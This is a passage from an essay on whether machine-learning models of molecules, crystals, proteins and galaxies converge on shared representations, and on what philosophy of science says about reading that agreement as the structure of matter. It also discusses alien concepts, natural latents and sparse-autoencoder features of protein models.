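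Its predictions also correlated less with the other models' predictions than those did with one another. Petersen and colleagues say this is because all the other models use some hand-coded chemical knowledge. If they are right, part of the agreement among ordinary chemistry models comes from features that chemists designed.

### Sequenced species and solved structures

Protein sequence models and structure models share more training data than their inputs suggest. ESM-2 was trained on UniRef, which includes the sequences of most proteins in the Protein Data Bank, so it probably learned from the sequences of many proteins whose structures were used to train ProteinMPNN. ESM-IF1 also learned from millions of structures that AlphaFold2 predicted for UniRef sequences. Many of the proteins are also evolutionarily related, which can lead both kinds of model to place the same proteins close together.

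Sequence databases also represent species unequally, which adds another bias. Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life*, found that these models systematically give proteins from some species higher probabilities than proteins from others, regardless of the protein, and that much of the difference comes from this unequal representation. The bias can hinder protein design, for example when the aim is to make a protein more heat-tolerant.

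Two models trained on UniRef could share this bias and so arrange proteins partly by how often biologists have sequenced their species. Ding and Steinhardt measured probabilities rather than embeddings, but the direction in ESM embeddings that separates viral from cellular proteins may be a related pattern. To measure the effect on alignment, researchers could take versions of one protein from equal numbers of well-sequenced and rarely sequenced species. If two models' embeddings matched mainly in how they separated these two groups, the databases would be the most likely reason.

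### Experiments that vary the overlap

Published models differ in too many ways to show how much shared data contributes to their similarity. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, therefore trained pairs of small networks and controlled what each pair had in common. In one experiment, both networks in a pair learned the same classes from datasets of equal size, and the share of identical examples ranged from none to all. The team tested image classifiers, an image-generating network and small language models, training ten pairs of image networks or six pairs of language models for each dataset. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly every case. The exceptions came from the image-generating network, which the team suspects was too small to learn rich representations.

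Another experiment kept the images identical and changed only the labels. Each image contained a shape, a digit and a colour.

| Overlap in task | First network learns | Second network learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shape | Digit |
| Partial (one of three versions) | Shape and digit | Shape and colour |
| Complete | Shape, digit and colour | Shape, digit and colour |

CKA rose with the overlap in labels even though the two networks had trained on the same images. Li and colleagues also increased shared examples and shared tasks together. They summarised each effect by the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the score. It was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 for both together.

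These values don't establish that shared tasks matter more than shared data. Mutual information measures how reliably CKA follows the overlap, so a small but very regular rise in CKA can produce a high value. The task experiment also used a different dataset, only one kind of network and only three levels of overlap.

Chance may also have contributed to the task result. A network that separates 800 classes usually needs more directions in its embedding than one that separates eight, and the CKA expected by chance grows with the number of directions. The classifiers' embeddings have 512 entries, so chance could account for a CKA of up to 0.05 with 10,000 test images, but up to 0.5 with about 1,000 test images.

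A more important limitation for chemistry is that pairs with no examples in common still learned from parts of the same collection, so they shared its classes, image format and curators' preferences. Splitting a database removes shared examples but leaves its biases in both halves. Two halves of the Materials Project, for example, would have no crystals in common, but both would consist mainly of crystals near equilibrium.

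### Errors that potentials have in common

Such a bias led three early universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, to underestimate the forces on atoms. The three differ in design, and the largest has about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, but all were trained on Materials Project calculations. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024), Deng, Choi and colleagues simulated 1,000 compounds at high temperature to obtain unusual arrangements of their atoms. For each compound, they fitted a line relating each potential's forces to the DFT forces. The slope was below 1 for more than 90 per cent of the compounds, which means that the predicted forces were too weak on average.

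Deng and colleagues call this *softening*, because the potentials make the energy surface too flat. The potentials therefore underestimate both the barriers that atoms must cross to move through a crystal and the frequencies at which atoms vibrate. Near the bottom of an energy valley, a displacement $x$ raises the energy by $\tfrac12 kx^2$, and the vibration frequency is proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. For one lithium compound, CHGNet's slope was 0.859. If its $k$ were too small by the same factor, its vibration frequencies would be $\sqrt{0.859}$, or about 93 per cent, of the DFT values.

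DFT supplied the correct answers in this test, so the softening is not an error of DFT. Deng and colleagues trace it to the training structures, most of which lie close to an energy minimum, where forces are small. Barroso-Luque and colleagues later supported this explanation when they found little or no softening in potentials of several designs trained on OMat24, which contains many distorted crystals. But the explanation may be incomplete. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes the underlying physical reasons as unknown, and *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) still treats softening as the typical failure outside the training domain.

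Potentials can share this error without having similar embeddings. Deng and colleagues corrected CHGNet for the lithium compound by multiplying its final energy by a constant fitted to a single DFT-labelled structure. The slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström. This correction leaves every embedding unchanged, so it can't affect any alignment score. Shared softening therefore doesn't explain why the potentials' embeddings are similar.

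OMat24 also contains errors that do come from the setup of its DFT calculations. Every calculation starts with the atoms' magnetic moments pointing the same way. In some compounds, the energy is lower when neighbouring moments point in opposite directions, and the calculation may never reach that state. Barroso-Luque and colleagues compared formation energies from OMat24's settings with those from the Materials Project for 423 compounds. The average difference was only 13.5 millielectronvolts per atom, but some magnetic compounds differed by more than 50. Two potentials trained on OMat24 can therefore give similar energies for a magnetic state that the real material doesn't adopt, and reducing their training error would bring those energies even closer together.

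### Similarity before training

Networks can also have similar representations before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and repeated the comparison with randomly initialised models.

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap among five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

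Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training drives them apart.

The CKA scores may be inflated, because the embeddings have more dimensions than there are problems. The neighbour scores are harder to dismiss, since random neighbours would give an overlap of about 0.006. But the untrained models share inputs as well as an architecture. A network with random weights still tends to give similar embeddings to prompts that share many words, and the problems came from four benchmarks with distinct styles. Similar wording within a benchmark might be enough to produce the neighbour score, though grouping prompts by benchmark alone would not be.

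The comparison also depends on the layer. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.944 for trained models in the middle layers, higher than the untrained score. The trained models' CKA is 0.274 in the layers after the point where a simple predictor can first be used to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Training may therefore make models more alike in some layers and less alike in others.

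Li and Walsh found no chemical groups in their untrained MACE potential, and they take this as confirmation that the shared geometry comes from training. This doesn't contradict the language-model result, because they tested whether one untrained network's map looked chemical, not whether two untrained networks agree. Two untrained potentials could agree closely even if neither map showed chemical groups.

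Prediction tests show more clearly what training adds. In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, training improved predictions of density, stiffness and magnetisation only slightly, but it added 38 to 41 percentage points to the explained variation in a crystal's stability relative to competing materials, and 27 to 30 points for the band gap, which separates metals from insulators. The inputs and architecture could therefore explain agreement about density, but hardly close agreement about stability. A direct counterpart to Usama and Chang's test would be to compute CKNNA between untrained versions of Orb and UMA.

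Chemical structure can also appear in a network without the usual architecture of potentials. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) describes an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, trained on OMol25 without the graph of nearby atoms that most potentials use. Its element embeddings still grouped the noble gases together and ordered the alkali metals as in the periodic table. The evidence for this is a two-dimensional map. The result weakens the architectural explanation but not the one based on shared data, because many conventional potentials are trained on the same data.

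### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive test would vary data, physical approximation and architecture independently. Researchers could choose two options for each and train a potential on all eight combinations, with three random starts for each combination. The resulting 24 potentials form 276 pairs. For each pair, let $D$, $F$ and $A$ equal 1 if the two potentials share their data, approximation or architecture, and 0 otherwise. The similarity scores $s$ could then be fitted with

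$$s=\beta_0+\beta_D D+\beta_F F+\beta_A A .$$

The coefficients $\beta_D$, $\beta_F$ and $\beta_A$ estimate how much each shared factor adds to the agreement between two potentials. The most important number is $\beta_0$, the agreement between potentials that share none of these factors, which would be measured directly on 36 pairs. In another 24 pairs, the two potentials would differ only in their random start, so their agreement would give a realistic ceiling.

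The two datasets should come from different sources, because two halves of one database would have the same biases. Each crystal type should appear in only one dataset, and some types should be kept out of both for testing. Barroso-Luque and colleagues found that potentials made larger errors on withheld crystal types than on withheld compositions or combinations of elements, so splitting by crystal type is the harder test. The two approximations should also differ as much as possible. PBE and r²SCAN may share some errors because both are DFT functionals. Coupled-cluster calculations would be more independent because they don't use a density functional, but they are practical mainly for small molecules.

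The test would also need untrained versions of each architecture and comparisons among structures with the same composition. Shared sources would be enough to explain the agreement among published potentials if $\beta_0$ were no higher than the agreement between untrained networks, but not if $\beta_0$ were close to the ceiling.

Chorna and colleagues have come closest to such a test. The table gives the errors they report for rebuilding one model's embeddings from another's, where 0 means a perfect reconstruction.

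| What differs between the models | Error with one linear map | Error with separate local maps |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset or functional (four MACE models) | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Output parts and some further training (two MACE models trained on OMat24) | about 0.33 | under 0.10 |
| Property predicted (two PET models) | 0.56 to 0.68 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| Design, data and training method (four potentials) | 0.66 | 0.37 |

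Two of the four MACE models in the top row were trained on the same structures, one with PBE energies and the other with r²SCAN energies. The errors between them were comparable to those between models trained on different datasets, which suggests that a potential's embeddings partly encode the approximation behind its labels. However, the two MACE models trained on OMat24 differed by about as much under a single linear map. Without repeated runs that differ only in their random initialization, it is unclear how much of the 0.31 comes from the data or the functional.

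The two PET models have nearly identical designs and learned from the same structures, but one predicts energies and forces and the other predicts the density of states, the number of electron levels a material has at each energy. Their embeddings differed almost as much as those of potentials that shared neither design nor data. As in the experiments with shapes and digits, what the networks learned to predict had a large effect on their embeddings. Some of the agreement among potentials may therefore come from their shared task of predicting energies and forces, and the eight-way test would not vary that task.

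*Out-of-training properties* includes two more matched comparisons, using simple predictors trained on the embeddings of 20,000 crystals. An Orb-v3 model trained on OMat24 and one trained on MPtrj plus Alexandria scored within 0.012 of each other on all nine properties. Orb-v3 and a MACE model, both trained on OMat24, scored 0.545 and 0.540 at identifying a crystal's symmetry class, while UMA scored 0.760. These comparisons measure what information the embeddings contain, not how they arrange crystals. The two Orb training sets are also related, because OMat24's structures were derived from Alexandria's.

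Researchers have also tested models on withheld families, but to answer other questions. In the same study, keeping related compounds out of the test set lowered the predictors' scores by at most 0.04. Rignanese also withheld whole combinations of elements, but his training and test crystals came from the same database. Nobody appears to have varied data, approximation and architecture together and measured alignment on families absent from all the training sets.

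Comparing string models with coordinate models needs a separate version of the test, because a string model has no physical approximation to change. Researchers could train a string model on molecules with one set of scaffolds and a potential on molecules with another, then compare the two on scaffolds absent from both training sets. Training a second potential on the string model's scaffolds would show how much of the agreement depends on training on the same molecules.

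## Whether agreement shows a structure of reality

Suppose that researchers ran this test, and that a string model and a potential trained on different scaffolds still agreed about new ones. Shared training molecules could no longer explain the agreement. To conclude that the models had found a structure in matter itself, the researchers would still need an argument with three premises:

1. Independent models agree about which substances are alike.
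2. Such agreement would be very unlikely unless a common cause produced it.
3. The structure of matter is the best candidate for that cause.

Philosophers of science were debating similar arguments long before neural networks, mostly to decide whether successful theories are true.

The first premise requires models that have nothing in common except the matter they represent. Most potentials fail this condition because they share databases and DFT labels, and there are less obvious links. Huh and colleagues point out that AI researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, and that some designs succeed because they suit the available processors. Both could make models alike even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. Developers of potentials also tend to refine the designs that lead public rankings, so a network that represented molecules in an unusual way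 and needed more work to become accurate might never appear in a comparison of published models.

A link between models matters only for the agreement it can explain. A shared crystal database can explain why two networks both place chlorine near bromine, but similar processors can't.

### Common causes

The second premise applies a principle from Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). If two events happen together more often than chance predicts, and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause. Holding that cause $C$ fixed makes the correlation disappear:

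$$P(A\cap B\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\,P(B\mid C),$$

and the same is true when $C$ is absent. Reichenbach called this *screening off*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre company whose two leading actors often eat together. The food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others, so each is ill on 17 per cent of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. On nights with tainted food, however, one actor's illness doesn't change the probability that the other is ill. If the actors had a second common cause of illness, such as a cold dressing room, their illnesses would still be correlated on those nights.

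Researchers can test embeddings in the same way, by holding a suspected cause of agreement fixed and checking whether the agreement remains. Subtracting each element's average embedding from the Orb-v3 and UMA embeddings left most of the agreement between the two models' last layers, so the elements alone don't explain it.

Screening off can't show whether the agreement comes from matter or from the databases, though, because matter also shapes the databases. Real energies influence DFT energies, which influence potentials. Even if holding the DFT energies fixed removed all agreement between two potentials, matter could still be the original cause. Only experiments that vary the data and the DFT approximation separately could measure how much each contributes to the agreement.

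The principle also has apparent counterexamples. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London are correlated because both have risen for centuries, but neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The rise of alignment with accuracy could partly be a correlation of this kind, since newer potentials also share more training data.

### Success and truth

The argument from agreement resembles the *no-miracles argument* for scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if these theories were not roughly true. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same argument to defend treating features found inside neural networks as real.

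Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, examine the charge that the no-miracles argument ignores how common true theories are to begin with. The same objection applies to inferring from neural networks' agreement that they have captured the structure of matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models agree closely with probability 0.9 if they have captured the structure, and still do so with probability 0.3 if they haven't, because they share data. If half of all pairs have captured it, close agreement raises the probability that a given pair has from 50 to 75 per cent. If only a tenth have, the probability rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Nobody knows the right starting figure. Magnus and Callender recommend arguing about particular theories instead of science as a whole. For models of matter, this would mean assessing agreement about functional groups separately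 from agreement about, say, the crystal forms of titanium dioxide.

Another objection comes from the history of science. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to *convergent realism*, the view that science is converging on the truth, which Larry Laudan attacked in 1981. Many theories that made successful predictions later turned out to be about things that don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) gives two examples, the ether theory of light and the caloric theory of heat, both of which correctly predicted new phenomena. Laudan concluded that success does not guarantee truth and that today's theories may also turn out to be wrong about what exists. By the same reasoning, accurate networks can be wrong about what exists even when many of them agree.

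Realists have replied to the historical argument in two ways that also apply to networks. *Realism* objects that the argument discounts the evidence for current theories without examining it. For a potential, such evidence includes its accuracy on new materials, which researchers can check directly. Other realists defend only the parts of a theory that its successful predictions depend on. For a potential, those would be the parts of the embedding that affect the energies and forces it predicts. Much of an embedding may not affect these predictions, so agreement or disagreement in those parts should count for little.

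### Structural realism

In 1989, John Worrall proposed a compromise called *structural realism*. He argued that we should trust how successful theories describe structure, the relations between things, but not how they describe the nature of those things. His example was Augustin-Jean Fresnel's nineteenth-century theory of light as a wave in a solid ether. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as a wave in an electromagnetic field, and physicists eventually abandoned the ether but kept much of Fresnel's mathematics.

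Chemistry has a similar case. Before Antoine Lavoisier, chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but they correctly classed burning, breathing and the rusting of metals as the same kind of process, and smelting as its reverse.

Structural realism suits the evidence from embeddings, because alignment scores compare only relations between inputs. *Reality and Practice*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, accepts Huh and colleagues' evidence but argues that their Platonic conclusion doesn't follow from purely relational mathematics. Researchers also disagree about which relations converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons changed both the scale and the kind of information compared, because neighbour scores depend on which inputs are near each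 other, while global scores such as CKA depend on numerical similarities. When the paper separates the two, it finds that relational structure converges even at the global scale, but agreement weakens as the tests demand closer numerical matches.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a problem for the idea that we know only the structure of the world. Three molecules can illustrate it. The relation "shares a group" links phenol to ethanol, because both have an OH group, and phenol to benzene, because both have a ring, but it doesn't link ethanol to benzene.

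Without the chemistry, the claim is only that *some* relation links one of three things to the other two, and doesn't link those two to each other. Standard logic counts any set of pairs as a relation, so this is true of any three things and requires only that at least three exist. For a spoon, the Moon and a piano, the pairs spoon–Moon and spoon–piano are such a relation. For the three molecules, the pairs ethanol–phenol and ethanol–benzene are an equally good one, with ethanol in the middle.

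This objection does not apply to the finding that two models are aligned. An alignment score compares the same molecules in both models by a specified relation, the closeness of their embeddings, so two unrelated models would rarely match. The objection does apply to the further inference that matter has the structure the models share, because any arrangement of molecules, even one produced by random numbers, fits some relation between them. To be informative about matter, a claim has to specify the relation. One such claim would be that elements with similar embeddings can replace each other in stable crystals.

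Structural realists have replied in several ways:

- Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggest counting only natural or causally important relations, which would exclude arbitrary lists. They also suggest adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this second approach works only with a restriction on relations that they reject.
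- James Ladyman denies that a relation is just a set of pairs. For him, the structure of the world includes what would happen in other circumstances.
- Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman fails to show that structural claims are uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for.

*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) adds that critics often overstate Newman's result. A purely structural version of a theory still has to fit the observations, so its content goes beyond how many things there are.

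Ladyman's reply is the most useful for chemistry because researchers can test it. Crystal-based embeddings place sulphur near selenium, while the text-based embedding mat2vec places sulphur near carbon. If the crystal-based arrangement reflects a structure of matter, it should predict which element substitutions will work in crystals nobody has made yet. The text-based arrangement also reflects something real, but part of what it reflects is what chemists write.

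### Statistics and reality

Even a correctly named relation may belong to the observations rather than to what lies behind them. Huh and colleagues' derivation ends with a table of how often observations occur together. In a footnote, they allow that the "events" behind the observations could be just labels for observations instead of physical states. The joint distribution of those labels would then itself be the Platonic reality.

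On that reading, the hypothesis is much easier to accept, but we learn little about matter from it. If chemists had spent the last century studying different compounds, matter would be the same, but PubChem would contain different molecules, and a string model trained on it would learn different statistics. This is less of a problem for potentials, because a molecule's energy doesn't depend on how often chemists study it, although researchers still choose which structures to calculate.

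*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share a semantic structure but calls the inference from that structure to a Platonic reality unmotivated. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two positions that researchers often take implicitly. Structural realists hold that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them, while structural idealists hold that people impose them to organise experience. Researchers who explain representations by a network's architecture and loss are closer to structural idealism. Phillip Isola, who helped propose the Platonic representation hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half the community finds it obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. These different positions may be one reason for the split.

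### What an embedding is about

In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026), Landau and Keren question whether similar embeddings represent the same thing at all. They start from a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Seeing a dog might cause a certain brain state that a horse in poor light sometimes causes too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and taking the horse for a dog is never a mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, and a theory of representation has to solve it by explaining how a state can be wrong.

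The same problem arises inside a potential. A number in the network might rise whenever an oxygen atom has a hydrogen attached. It might also track PBE's estimate of the bond's energy, and rise for a few other arrangements that the network doesn't distinguish from an OH group. The correlations don't show which of these the number represents. Finding a matching number in a second potential doesn't show it either, because that number could have all the same correlations.

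Many philosophers explain what a state represents by its function. On one influential view, a brain state represents dogs because evolution selected it for helping animals respond to dogs. Neural networks have no such evolutionary history, but Nicholas Shea's version of the view allows a system to acquire functions through learning and feedback. Landau and Keren therefore propose studying representations through tasks. Researchers would identify the internal states that matter for a task, find which later parts of the network use them, and test how they contribute to success and failure.

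Under this proposal, two different kinds of model could arrange molecules identically and still represent different things. Training corrects a potential whenever its energies differ from DFT's, so its embeddings arguably represent energies according to DFT. MoLFormer's training instead corrects wrong token predictions, so its embeddings arguably represent which atoms and symbols fit together in a string. But feedback can continue after training, and if laboratories keep only the potentials whose simulations match experiments, those potentials also have a link to real matter.

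Landau and Keren also claim support from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which found that wider networks look more alike by chance. That is a different problem, because even a perfectly calibrated similarity score would not show what the embeddings represent.

### Testing agreement against galaxies

Astronomers can measure how closely models agree and compare that with physical properties the models were never trained to predict. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) did this with eleven families of models. Almost all had learned from everyday pictures or text, so shared astronomical data can't explain most of the agreement.

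The team used images of the same galaxies from different telescopes, including visible-light images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam in Hawaii and infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, as well as spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength. They had estimates of three properties for 45,000 galaxies: redshift (how far the expansion of space has stretched the galaxy's light, which indicates distance), the total mass of its stars, and the rate at which it forms stars relative to that mass. They trained linear predictors to estimate these properties from each model's embeddings. Larger models generally gave better predictions, with rank correlations of 0.59 for visible light and 0.51 for infrared.

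They then tested whether models that predict the properties better are also more closely aligned, using calibrated scores.

| Comparison | Shared neighbours | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring sizes of one model family | Rise with prediction quality (correlation 0.68 to 0.72) | No significant trend |
| One model's embeddings of images from two telescopes | Rise | No significant trend |
| Image models against a model of spectra | Rise | Borderline |
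| Each model against all the others | Rise (correlation 0.43 to 0.46) | No significant trend |

The comparison with spectra is the best evidence that the agreement comes from the galaxies themselves. A spectrum is a series of brightness values and looks nothing like a picture, so similar-looking inputs can't explain the agreement. Borrell and colleagues also took the embeddings of 21 pairs of models and removed the directions that predict the three properties. Both alignment scores fell in every pair, whereas removing random directions didn't lower them.

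DINOv3, a family of vision models, was an important exception, so the team left it out of the tests in the table. Its larger versions predicted the properties at least as well as the smaller ones but agreed less with other families. They came to resemble the large teacher model used to train them. A model can therefore improve without becoming more like the others.

The physical properties are also less independent than laboratory measurements would be, because astronomers estimated them by fitting theoretical templates to the galaxies' brightness in many images. Models could also agree about relations between these properties that partly reflect what telescopes can detect. For example, distant galaxies in such samples tend to be massive because telescopes miss the fainter ones.

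In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) put the agreement to practical use by rescaling the embeddings from 22 models, joining them and compressing the result to 1,024 numbers per galaxy. The combination outperformed all 22 models on 19 of 21 measures. In predicting redshift from visible-light images, it explained 52 per cent of the variation, compared with 45 per cent for the best single model. Smith and Sourav see each model as a noisy view of one common structure, so that combining them cancels the noise. But combining models would also help if each contained information that the others lacked. Models from different families combined better than random selections, which fits both explanations.

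Smith and Sourav also found a case where all the models agreed with one another but not with astronomers' expectations. Because distant galaxies in the sample tend to be massive, they expected the directions that predict redshift and mass to point partly the same way. For the visible-light images, the two directions pointed partly opposite ways in all 22 models, and only the combined embedding showed the expected alignment. This isn't necessarily an error in the models, because the angle between two such directions also depends on how the embedding's other entries vary, but it is a reason not to treat agreement among models as proof.

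### Shared neighbours without shared predictions

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, examined every layer of 36 models in 139 comparisons between surveys. Every comparison showed significant agreement about which objects are neighbours, even after correcting for the search across layers. As a harder test, they trained a predictor of redshift on a model's embeddings of one telescope's images and applied it, unchanged, to the same model's embeddings of the other telescope's images. Within one telescope's images, the predictors had an average $R^2$ of 0.50. Across telescopes, $R^2$ was negative for all 31 models tested, with a median of −1.43.

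This rules out a common set of coordinates that researchers could use without adjustment, but it doesn't show that the physical information is missing. If switching telescopes shifted all of a model's embeddings by the same amount, every predicted redshift would be off by a constant. A constant error of 1.56 standard deviations would give an $R^2$ of −1.43 even if the predictions were otherwise perfect. Duraphe and colleagues acknowledge that a fitted adapter might restore the predictions, and a fitted map did work between Orb-v3 and UMA.

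They also found that larger models were not more closely aligned after controlling for width, survey and model family. Borrell and colleagues had found that alignment rose modestly with size, and that the rise was clearer when DINOv3 was excluded.

In their most informative test of the third premise, Duraphe and colleagues screened off a galaxy's brightness, colour and redshift by removing everything in the final embeddings that a linear fit could predict from these properties. About 97 per cent of the agreement on neighbours remained, compared with 71 per cent of CKA. Most of the agreement on neighbours therefore comes from something other than a linear effect of these three properties, possibly shape, size or nearby objects that happen to be in the picture. Shuffling which galaxy was which reduced this agreement almost to zero, so it does depend on the individual galaxies.

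Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test on molecules. It would check whether string models and potentials that align more closely also predict laboratory measurements, such as boiling points, more accurately. Researchers could then remove the effects of composition, size and the measured properties, and see how much agreement is left.

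## What convergence would imply for concepts that humans lack

If models of matter converge because matter has a structure to find, human chemists should have found much of that structure too. Even a very capable AI system would then have concepts much like ours, and people could learn the rest. But alignment scores compare models with other models, so they can't support this conclusion without a separate reason to think that human concepts match the representation the models share.

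### What would count as alien

An *alien concept* is a distinction that a model draws and uses but that no human concept captures. The definition requires use because an embedding separates inputs in countless ways, most of which may not affect the model's answers. Researchers can test whether a model uses a distinction by removing the part of the embedding that carries it and checking whether the predictions change.

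Humans could learn some of the concepts they lack. Before the 1890s, chemists had no concept of a noble gas, but they acquired one within a few years of isolating argon. If a model had represented noble gases as a distinct group earlier, chemists could have learned the concept from it.

People could describe other alien concepts only from the outside. Zoologists can record a bat's calls with ultrasonic microphones and predict which way it will turn, but they can't perceive an insect by its echo. Similarly, a biologist might use software to predict which proteins activate part of a network without seeing what those proteins have in common.

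The most extreme alien concept would be one that people couldn't grasp at all. Evidence for it would be hard to recognise, because showing that a network uses a concept requires describing some of what the concept does.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made the fullest argument against alien concepts when he set out the *natural abstraction hypothesis* in 2021. Its premise is that the world can be summarized briefly. For example, an engineer who needs to know how a gas will push on a piston can use its temperature and pressure and ignore the positions of its molecules. Wentworth adds that very different learning systems will find the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use in everyday thought.

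In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell turn part of this into a theorem. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables, called latents. They ask when one agent's latent must be a function of the other's.

Suppose that every grain in a powder of titanium dioxide has the same crystal form, either rutile or anatase. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be X-ray measurements of two grains, and let $\Lambda$ be the crystal form. It is a *natural latent* if

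$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The left-hand condition is Reichenbach's screening off, with the crystal form as the common cause. The right-hand condition means that either grain alone is enough to identify the form.

Suppose that another agent explains the link between the grains with a different latent, $\Lambda'$. Given $\Lambda'$, the two measurements are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and quantities that are both independent and always equal can't vary. Each value of $\Lambda'$ must therefore correspond to a single crystal form, so $\Lambda'$ distinguishes rutile from anatase, whatever other information it contains.

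Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions guarantee translation. They expect systems with limited capacity to find natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the observations are linked.

The theorem gives more assurance that models have human concepts than that humans have the models' concepts. If "rutile" is a natural latent, any model that explains why the grains resemble each other must contain it. But the theorem guarantees that people have a model's concepts only if their own latents explain the same observations as well as the model does. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, trained its protein language model ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences. No biologist could predict hidden amino acids across all of them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that biologists have ESMC's concepts.

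### Agreement that leaves people out

Models can also share a distinction that nobody made before the models existed. A good candidate is the direction in ESM embeddings that runs from cellular proteins through viral ones to random sequences. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* calls it a "nativeness axis" and finds it across several families of ESM models. Position on the axis tracks how well a model can predict a protein's hidden amino acids. Anyone with the model can compute that, so people can describe the distinction in terms of the model's predictions. But the distinction may reflect the scarcity of viral proteins in the training data more than anything about the proteins themselves.

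Much of the measured agreement, such as the agreement between image and text models, is also coarse, which leaves more room for concepts that humans lack. A model could share our broad categories and still divide each one in ways we don't.

We also can't infer what happens on new molecules from agreement on known ones. Potentials trained on crystals had similar representations of large molecules but predicted their energies badly. A model's internal distinction might match the chemist's concept of an acid group on every molecule in a database but differ from it on an unfamiliar one, and comparisons within the database could not reveal the difference.

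### Splitting protein embeddings into features

Protein language models are a good place to look for concepts that humans lack because they are trained mainly on sequences rather than human descriptions. Biologists also have large catalogues of known protein parts to compare with what the models learn.

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Bangachev and colleagues used to look for attributes that models share. It approximates an embedding $\mathbf{x}$ by a sum:

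$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a *feature*, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active it is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Simon and Zou (2024) used this method in *InterPLM* to expand the 320 numbers in each layer of the smallest ESM-2 into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that curators have reviewed.

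They counted a feature as matching a label when its F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, was above 0.5. Precision $P$ is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that carry the label. Recall $R$ is the share of labelled domains in which the feature is active. One feature is active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 when counted by amino acid and 1.0 when counted by domain. Counting by domain is sensible, but it lets a feature match a human label while marking something much narrower.

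In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, covering 143 concepts in total. The network's individual neurons gave at most 46 matches per layer and covered 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights and repeated the procedure, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched single amino acids. The matches to biological concepts therefore depend on what the network learned.

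*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features from an ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters covered 49 per cent of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the smallest version. This supports the part of Wentworth's hypothesis about human concepts, since the better model contained more of them. But the paper also found at most 2,677 matches between features and concepts among 20,480 features, so most features had no match.

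*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, reports labels for 13.7 per cent of features, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained autoencoder. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* tested features against database labels, sequence patterns, position and the local shape of the protein chain. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that GPT-5 wrote a description of every ESMC feature.

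| Source | Model | What counts as explained | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
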